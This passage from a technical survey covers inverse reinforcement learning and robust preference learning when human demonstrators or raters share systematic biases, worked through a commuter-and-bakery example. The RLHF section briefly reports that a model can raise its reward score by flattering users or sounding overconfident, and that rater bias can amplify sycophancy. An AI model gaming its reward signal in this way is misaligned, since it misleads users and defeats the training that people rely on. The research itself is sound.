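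They also bound D for particular biases. The bound is 40 for a person who discounts the future too heavily, with a factor of 0.8 where the learner assumes 0.9, when there are 4 actions and rewards are at most 1. That is over 100 times the commuter's D, so the bound is too loose to be useful in this case.

### Experiments with biased demonstrators

Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than these constants. In three gridworlds, the learner had to infer the reward for reaching a distant goal, while a nearer waypoint gave a reward of 1. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction, which made them too willing to walk past lava. Others were short-sighted and stopped at the waypoint too often. In both cases, small differences in the policy led to small errors in the inferred reward.

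Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's position. Its error fell steadily as the researchers gradually replaced a near-optimal model of the player with a policy trained on the human data.

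This is good evidence that better human models help, but weaker evidence that errors stay small in general, because each experiment had only one unknown number, in a known range. The learner could therefore misplace the pad but not conclude that the players wanted to crash.

*Human irrationality* (2021) reports less reassuring results for a learner that ignores the bias. It compares a learner that knows the demonstrator's bias with one that always assumes Boltzmann rationality, in random decision processes and a driving environment. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between the biases. In one gridworld, a demonstrator who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a poor reward at the bottom because a better one at the top is too far away to notice. The Boltzmann learner infers that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one.

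These two sets of results are compatible, because a learner does well with a nearly correct model and badly when it applies the default model to a strongly biased person. Neither learner used an ambiguity set.

### Which biases the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022) study exactly which misspecifications are harmless, assuming unlimited data. Suppose the learner assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and only needs a reward with the right optimal policies. It will succeed if, in every state, the demonstrator takes the best actions more often than any others and takes every action with some positive probability. Her behavior can otherwise take any form, so noise does no harm even if it depends on the situation or makes some mistakes much more common than others.

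The commuter fails this test because she takes the worse route more often than the better one. She would pass if the bakery had raised the worse route's share of her trips from 30% to only 49%. More data would then help as intended, although the learner would need about 18,000 trips before a Hoeffding set excluded an even split.

Ranking all policies correctly is a stricter requirement than finding the best one. To meet it, a learner using the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about β, and one using maximum causal entropy IRL can be wrong only about the weight it gives to randomness. The assumption that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal tolerates no misspecification. None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics.

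In that paper, a reward is either equivalent to the true one or not. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measure the distance between two rewards, which is 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove that for any behavioral model that is continuous in the reward, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can move the inferred reward by a distance of almost 1.

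The commuter example suggests that this result is less damaging than it sounds. If the commuter takes the short route on 50.1% of trips, the learner infers that it is better, and at 49.9% it infers the opposite, even though her policy has barely changed. With β = 1, the two routes differ in reward by only 0.004, so ranking them wrongly loses almost no reward. The loss would be large only if she cared a lot about the choice but chose almost at random. The learner can't rule that out, because her choices don't determine the scale of the reward.

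Even a small error in the discount factor can lead to a reward that ranks policies very differently. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 cannot detect an extra 0.99 · v(s′) − v(s) in the reward, where v is any function of the state. If the true factor is 0.98, each step leaves 0.01 · v(s′) uncanceled. When v(s′) is 1,000, that adds 10 to the reward for that step, which can outweigh the rest of it. Errors in the dynamics can have a similar effect.

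Viano and colleagues' bound implies that a small mismatch in the dynamics lowers the learner's return only slightly. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result because the bound concerns the return of one policy under a reward of limited size, whereas Skalse and Abate consider the ranking of all policies under any reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of the worst cases. A reward built from a few bounded features may exclude such large hidden terms, provided the true reward has that form.

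They also criticize Hong and colleagues for measuring errors by the ordinary distance between reward parameters. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close by that measure but make opposite behavior optimal. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward fits the data best, which is often false. The criticism is fair, though it matters less in the two-route example, where Δ is a single number with a meaningful zero.

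*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) agrees with the pessimistic results and calls reward inference highly brittle to misspecification. But the dispute matters less than it seems for sets sized for sampling error, because even the optimistic results imply a small reward error only when the human model is nearly right, and recording more trips does not make that model more accurate.

### Why behavior alone cannot reveal the bias

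Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner cannot infer both the reward and the bias from demonstrations without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into behavior and includes all of the person's biases. For every reward and every policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward is.

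The commuter's 70% has at least four explanations:

- She prefers the short route by 0.85 and chooses noisily.
- She prefers the long route by 0.85, but the smell of bread adds 1.69 to the appeal of the short one.
- She prefers the long route by 0.85 and tends to choose what she likes less.
- She has no preference and follows a habit.

All four will always predict the same trips. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the policy perfectly, which corresponds to an ambiguity set with a radius of zero. The learner is still uncertain about the rule linking rewards to choices, and a set of possible behaviors of any size does not represent that uncertainty.

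Observing the same person in several environments often reduces ordinary ambiguity in IRL, but it does not necessarily reduce ambiguity from systematic bias, because a different planner can account for the behavior in every environment.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and planner. Reversing the signs of both leaves the behavior unchanged and adds only a few instructions to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish a person who pursues her goals from one who has the opposite goals and acts against them. An explanation in which the person greedily maximizes a reward for doing whatever she does is also close to the simplest possible.

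They also argue that the explanation we would consider reasonable is much more complicated, because it has to specify every human bias in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim about complexity is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments, but the problem with reversed signs doesn't depend on it. All of the results assume a reasonable programming language.

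They add, using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, that whatever a learner does, some reward makes its regret at least half the worst possible. In the two-route example, if the true Δ could be 0.85 or −0.85, every policy risks losing at least 0.42 per trip. The coin flip limits the average loss to that amount, so a wide ambiguity set already gives the best guarantee available without assumptions about the bias.

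People often agree when they judge each other's preferences and mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what counts as a plausible goal or a mistake. One such assumption is that the most common action is the best one. It would rule out the bakery explanation, which is the true one in this example. The commuter's trips also can't settle whether stopping for bread is a bias or something she enjoys, and the unbiased policy isn't well defined until someone makes that judgment.

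### Who the demonstrators were

If robust methods did protect against systematic bias in practice, experiments with biased demonstrators could show it. The main experiments described so far on uncertain behavior, recorded data and dynamics include the following demonstrators:

| Experiment | Demonstrator | Source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Bashiri and colleagues, gridworld | Optimal policy | None |
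| Bashiri and colleagues, highway | Maximum entropy policy | Random choices |
| Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2024 | Simulated radars that maximize known utilities | Random noise in the recorded signals |
| Aboudonia and Hovakimyan | Flight planner | None added |
| BE-DROIL | Policies trained by reinforcement learning | None added |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Pretrained behavior foundation model | None added |

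None of these demonstrators was a person, and none was deliberately given a systematic bias. Syed and Schapire did test systematically bad drivers, but the protection there probably came from specifying in advance whether each feature was good or bad.

Snow and Krishnamurthy introduced a different kind of systematic error, apparently by accident, in the recorded data rather than in the radars' choices. They raise low values to 0.01, so when the true value is zero, the recorded value is about 0.4 too high on average. They did not test the effect of this error separately.

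The work on misspecified human models studied people and simulated biases but did not test distributionally robust learners. Hong and colleagues' lander data would suit such a test because the pad's true position is known and the players tended to make the same mistake. Researchers could measure whether any radius of the uncertainty set brings the inferred position closer to the true one.

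## Ambiguity sets designed to cover bias

To design an ambiguity set that contains the demonstrator's unbiased policy, the designer must know something about the bias that the demonstrations do not show. The proposals below, most of them from outside IRL, get this knowledge from different sources.

### A radius in two parts

Let εₙ be the usual radius for sampling error with n demonstrations, and let b be the largest plausible distance between the demonstrator's actual and unbiased policies. If a ball of radius εₙ contains the actual policy, then a ball of radius εₙ + b with the same center contains the unbiased one, by the triangle inequality. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues allow for recording noise in the same way.

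The designer can estimate b from tasks with a known reward, such as games or paid choices where a researcher sets the payoffs. In each task, the designer measures the bias as the gap between the demonstrator's observed choices and those the Boltzmann-rational model predicts for the true reward. If the designer measures 19 such gaps accurately and sets b to the largest, the gap in a new task will be no larger than b with probability at least 95%. This assumes that the new task is exchangeable with the others, meaning that any of the 20 was equally likely to have the largest gap. That assumption is doubtful for the commuter if none of the 19 tasks involved a bakery.

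Even with a correct value of b, the robust estimate loses a lot of information. The table shows the robust estimate of Δ with unlimited trips, so that only the effect of b remains.

| Observed share | Ordinary estimate | b = 0.1 | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.73 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.09 | 0.36 |

With b = 0.4, the size of the commuter's bias, the learner infers no preference from any share between 10% and 90%. There is also less theory for sets that do not shrink. According to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), their guarantees mostly bound the worst-case loss over the set and do not directly describe performance under the particular shift that occurs.

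A second source of data with a different bias can recover some of the lost information. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Rychener, Esteban-Pérez and colleagues, 2024) draws a ball around the data from each biased source and keeps only the distributions that lie in all of the balls. Suppose the commuter also writes down each evening which route she intends to take, and chooses the short one 25% of the time. If her trips are within 40 percentage points of her unbiased share for the short route and her plans are within 15, the first ball runs from 30% to 100% and the second from 10% to 40%. They overlap only between 30% and 40%, so the learner correctly infers that the long route is better. This result depends on both bounds being right. If the balls do not overlap, at least one bound is too small, but an overlap does not prove that either is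 large enough.

### When only some demonstrations are bad

Contamination models assume that most of the data come from the right distribution. In Huber's version, a fraction 1 − ε does, and the remaining fraction ε can come from any distribution.

Ordinary Wasserstein balls handle such data badly. Suppose 100 drives took 20 minutes each, but a clock error added 480 minutes to the recorded times of 10 of them. The Wasserstein distance between the true and recorded durations is 48 minutes, and a ball that wide also allows every drive to take over an hour. Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld (2021), in *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport*, define a distance that allows a fraction ε of the probability to be discarded from each distribution first. With ε = 10%, the distance in this example is zero. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023) builds an ambiguity set from this distance, with a radius for small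 errors throughout the data and a separate allowance for gross errors in up to 49% of it.

The two kinds of protection conflict because an adversary that reweights the record emphasizes the examples with the highest losses, which are often the corrupted ones. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) describes training only on the highest losses as the opposite, in this sense, of robust estimation from contaminated data. It also argues that the combined ambiguity set in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* has several drawbacks, including that it cannot express the basic problem of estimating a mean under some kinds of shift.

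*From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) describes another combination, in which total variation covers the corruption and KL divergence covers sampling error. But if the loss is unbounded, allowing for even a little corruption makes the worst case infinite. This would happen in maximum entropy IRL if the feature totals were unbounded, because the adversary could move a little probability to trajectories with arbitrarily high losses.

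These methods suit data in which a few drivers were hostile or a few sensors failed, but not data in which most drivers share a bias. If nine commuters take the short route on 70% of trips because of the bakery, and a tenth commuter resists the bakery and takes that route on 30%, the tenth commuter looks like the outlier. Discarding that commuter's trips raises the average share of short-route trips from 66% to 70%, further from the unbiased 30%.

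Under Huber's model, at least 57% of a single commuter's trips must be contaminated to change an unbiased share of 30% into an observed 70%, which contradicts the assumption that most trips are good. A total variation allowance of 0.4 would cover the change, but this is the same as setting b = 0.4.

### Sets shaped like a known bias

A ball extends equally in every direction, so one large enough to contain a particular bias also contains the opposite bias and many patterns that no person would follow. *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2023) aims for sets that contain the true distribution with high probability but exclude implausible ones. One way to build such a set for a biased demonstrator is to vary only the parameters of a behavioral model.

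Suppose a person chooses equally often between a snack worth 1 now and a health benefit worth x ten steps later. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, equal frequencies mean equal discounted values, so x = 1/γ¹⁰, where γ is the discount factor the person acts on.

| Discount factor | Inferred x | Value of the benefit to a learner with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| 0.90 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
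| 0.95 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

If the designer is confident that the person's discount factor γ is between 0.8 and 0.95, every reward in the set makes the health benefit the better choice for a learner that plans with γ = 0.99. A learner that instead assumes the person's γ is 0.99 and draws a ball around the person's choices remains indifferent at any radius.

A range for the bakery's effect would help with the commuter. If the bakery adds between 1 and 2 to the appeal of the short route, the true Δ is between −1.15 and −0.15, and the learner should take the long route. A range for the rationality parameter β would not help, because β does not affect the sign of the commuter's inferred Δ.

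The obvious weakness is that the list of biases may be incomplete. For instance, people who compare a language model's answers tend to favor longer ones. *BA-DPO* (2026) models each rater's bias as extra appeal for answers with a declared attribute, such as length, and removes it. In its experiments, correcting for length did not remove a bias involving a second attribute. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a partial correction can shift the problem to another bias. A model that can no longer raise its score by writing more may instead flatter the user or sound more confident.

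Even a correct model of the bias may not determine the reward well enough for planning. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers a learner that knows exactly how the demonstrator discounts the future but plans with a different discount function. In some environments, the demonstrator's behavior leaves the reward too ambiguous for the learner to find the right policy. The snack example avoids this problem because it has only one unknown reward. An ambiguity set designed to cover bias may therefore need to restrict the possible rewards as well as include a range of biases.

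### Calibrating the set on held-out decisions

Lin, Delage and Chan (2024), in *Conformal Inverse Optimization*, learn the size of a set from decisions alone. They study people who minimize a cost that is linear in unknown parameters θ, such as the perceived travel time on each road. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the parameters from part of the data.
2. For each held-out decision, find the smallest angle between the estimate and any parameters that would make that decision optimal.
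3. Choose an angle α that is large enough for a fraction of about γ of the held-out decisions (γ is a confidence level here). The set contains all parameters within α of the estimate.
4. Recommend the decision with the lowest worst-case cost over the set.

If past and future decisions are independent draws from the same distribution, then with probability at least γ the set contains some parameters that make the next person's decision optimal. The guarantee holds whatever distribution the perceived parameters follow. But it concerns the next person's decision, and the true parameters may lie outside the set.

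A commuter choosing between two routes shows the difference. With suboptimality as the loss, the best estimate gives both routes equal reward, since every trip is then optimal. This includes the held-out trips, so α is zero. The set contains only this estimate, and it covers 100% of her future trips but does not contain her true reward. If the initial estimate favors the short route instead, the set expands just far enough to include equal rewards, and the robust recommendation is still the short route.

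Lin and colleagues also bound the loss under the true parameters, assuming that the average perceived parameters are within a known distance σ of the true ones. σ appears directly in the bound and does not shrink with more data, so it plays the same role as b. The method calibrates α but provides no way to estimate σ.

In the experiments, 1,000 simulated people solved shortest-path or knapsack problems. The method reduced the loss under the true parameters by 20% to 30% for shortest paths and by 40% to 57% for knapsacks, compared with using the point estimate alone. Each person's perceived parameters were the true ones multiplied by random factors between 0.5 and 2, plus random noise. The factors average 1.25, which doesn't bias the choice of route because multiplying every cost by 1.25 leaves the same route cheapest. The errors that could change the decisions were therefore mostly random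 rather than systematic.

The method has one clear advantage over a Wasserstein ball around the recorded choices. Lin and colleagues construct a small problem in which the ordinary estimate can lead to arbitrarily large losses. The robust estimator of Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues can return the same bad estimate, while a cone of parameters around that estimate leads to the best decision. The perceived parameters are spread evenly on both sides of the true ones, so this too is an example of random error.

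### When every model on the list is wrong

Economists have a way to combine a list of specific explanations with the suspicion that none is exactly right. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent's earlier work on robust control started from a single reference model and penalized alternatives by their KL divergence from it. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, start from a set Q of "structured models", each of which has a substantive motivation, and treat all of them as simplifications. Their criterion is

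maximize over x the smallest value, over P, of { E_P[u(x)] + λ · min over q in Q of KL(P, q) }

where u(x) is the payoff from decision x. The adversary can use any model in Q for free but pays to leave the set. A very large λ expresses confidence that Q contains the truth, and a smaller λ allows larger departures.

For the commuter, Q could contain the explanations in which the bakery adds between 1 and 2 to the appeal of the short route. Switching her to the long route then gains an average of m per trip, with m between 0.15 and 1.15. If the gain is normally distributed across days with a standard deviation of 0.5, the worst case for a given m is m − 0.125/λ. At λ = 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.15 − 0.125 = 0.025, so the learner switches her to the long route. At λ = 0.5, it is 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10, so the learner leaves her on the short route.

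This lets the designer specify which biases are plausible separately from how far to trust that list, whereas a single radius combines the two. But the traveler's trips can't determine λ, and the penalty doesn't make up for an explanation missing from Q. If Q contains only the explanation that she prefers the short route by 0.85, the average gain from switching is −0.85, and allowing for misspecification makes switching look even worse.

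### Robust training on preference labels

The largest recent body of experiments on robust preference inference comes from language models. In the standard procedure, people compare two answers to a prompt, and researchers fit a reward model to their choices using the two-option version of the Boltzmann-rational model. They then train the language model to produce answers that receive a high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons. Both methods infer preferences from choices, as IRL does, so a bias shared by the people comparing the answers creates the same problem as in the bakery example.

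Most of the robust versions of RLHF target changes in who is asking or what they want. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) minimizes the loss for the worst-off group of people, which requires knowing the groups. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, place a total variation set around the training comparisons and test on unfamiliar prompts and tasks. On a reward-model benchmark, the average score was 72.3 with ordinary training and 72.9 with a radius of 0.2, a difference about the size of the standard errors. The score fell to 61.0 with a radius of 0.4 and 46.4 with a radius of 1. Their robust version of DPO degraded less at larger radii. In both versions the adversary only reweights recorded comparisons, so it cannot reverse a label that every rater got wrong.

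Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) use Wasserstein and KL sets in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a small language model on simulated labels that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then scored it with rewards that gave increasing weight to anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the two rewards were similar but got much worse as they diverged, while the robust versions stayed stable. Formally, this resembles a biased labeler, since the reward that produced the labels differed from the one that scored the model, but the researchers meant it to represent users with different tastes. The robust methods also learn more slowly, at least in the proven bounds, where halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for ordinary DPO.

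Other studies test wrong labels. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, use separate radii for the mix of groups, the prompts and the labels. The label radius ρ lets the adversary flip each label with probability up to ρ. The best preference margin, which corresponds to Δ, is then

ln((1 − ρ) / ρ)

for ρ below 1/2, and zero from there on. A radius of 0.1 gives 2.2 and a radius of 0.3 gives 0.85, but no radius gives a negative margin. As in the commuter example, robustness can weaken an inferred preference but not reverse it.

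Jian and Yang tested their method against random label flips and an attack that flips the labels of the most clear-cut comparisons. It beat the alternatives when the attack affected a large share of the labels. Those flips follow an attacker's pattern rather than a common human tendency. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends label robustness to rankings of several answers and reports better performance under noise.

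Random flips are a poor model of shared bias. If each of the commuter's choices were flipped independently with probability ε, her unbiased share of 30% would become 30% + 40% · ε, which reaches 70% only if every choice is flipped. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for a known flip rate that divides by 1 − 2ε, so it fails at ε = 1/2, and random flips reverse a majority only above that rate. The method in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adjusts only the comparisons that its model contradicts, and it works well when 10% to 30% of labels are flipped. If most raters shared a bias, the model would probably learn it, and the method would then adjust the unbiased labels instead of the biased ones.

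Raters do seem to share biases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if raters favor answers that agree with the user, the learned reward will too, even with unlimited data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether working conditions shift many raters' judgments together. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) deliberately flipped 6.56% of labels to favor long answers or 4.17% to favor sycophantic ones. It tested ways to detect the bias but did not test robust training.

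The closest test of robust training under systematic labeler bias comes from image generation. *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained an image model on 1,250 comparisons labeled by people and 3,750 labeled by an AI model. The AI labels agreed with people about 80% of the time, and the disagreements followed recognizable patterns. For comparison, it also flipped 20% of the human labels at random. The scores below come from an automatic measure of human preference.

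| Method | AI labels | Random flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 21.71 | 21.49 |
| Distributionally robust DPO | 21.63 | 21.66 |
| Label smoothing | 21.64 | 21.62 |
| DeDPO | 21.91 | 21.72 |

Distributionally robust training helped when the errors were random, but did slightly worse than ordinary training when they were systematic. This is one comparison with one image model, and the biased labeler was not a person, but the result is what we would expect from the commuter example.

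DeDPO did best in both cases because it uses the human labels to measure the AI's errors. It computes the loss on all the comparisons with the AI's labels, then adds the average difference between the loss with human labels and the loss with AI labels on the comparisons that have both. This correction estimates the direction and size of the bias, and the estimate is unbiased if the human labels are right and cover a representative sample.

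When people are the biased labelers, the trusted data have to come from somewhere else. For the commuter, they could be her trips on mornings when the bakery is closed. If she takes the short route on 30% of 100 such trips, the Hoeffding set runs from 16% to 44% and excludes an even split, so the learner infers that she prefers the long route. The designer still has to assume that her choices on those mornings reflect what she wants. The other trips then add information only about situations that the closed-bakery mornings don't cover, and only if the bakery's effect is similar in those situations.
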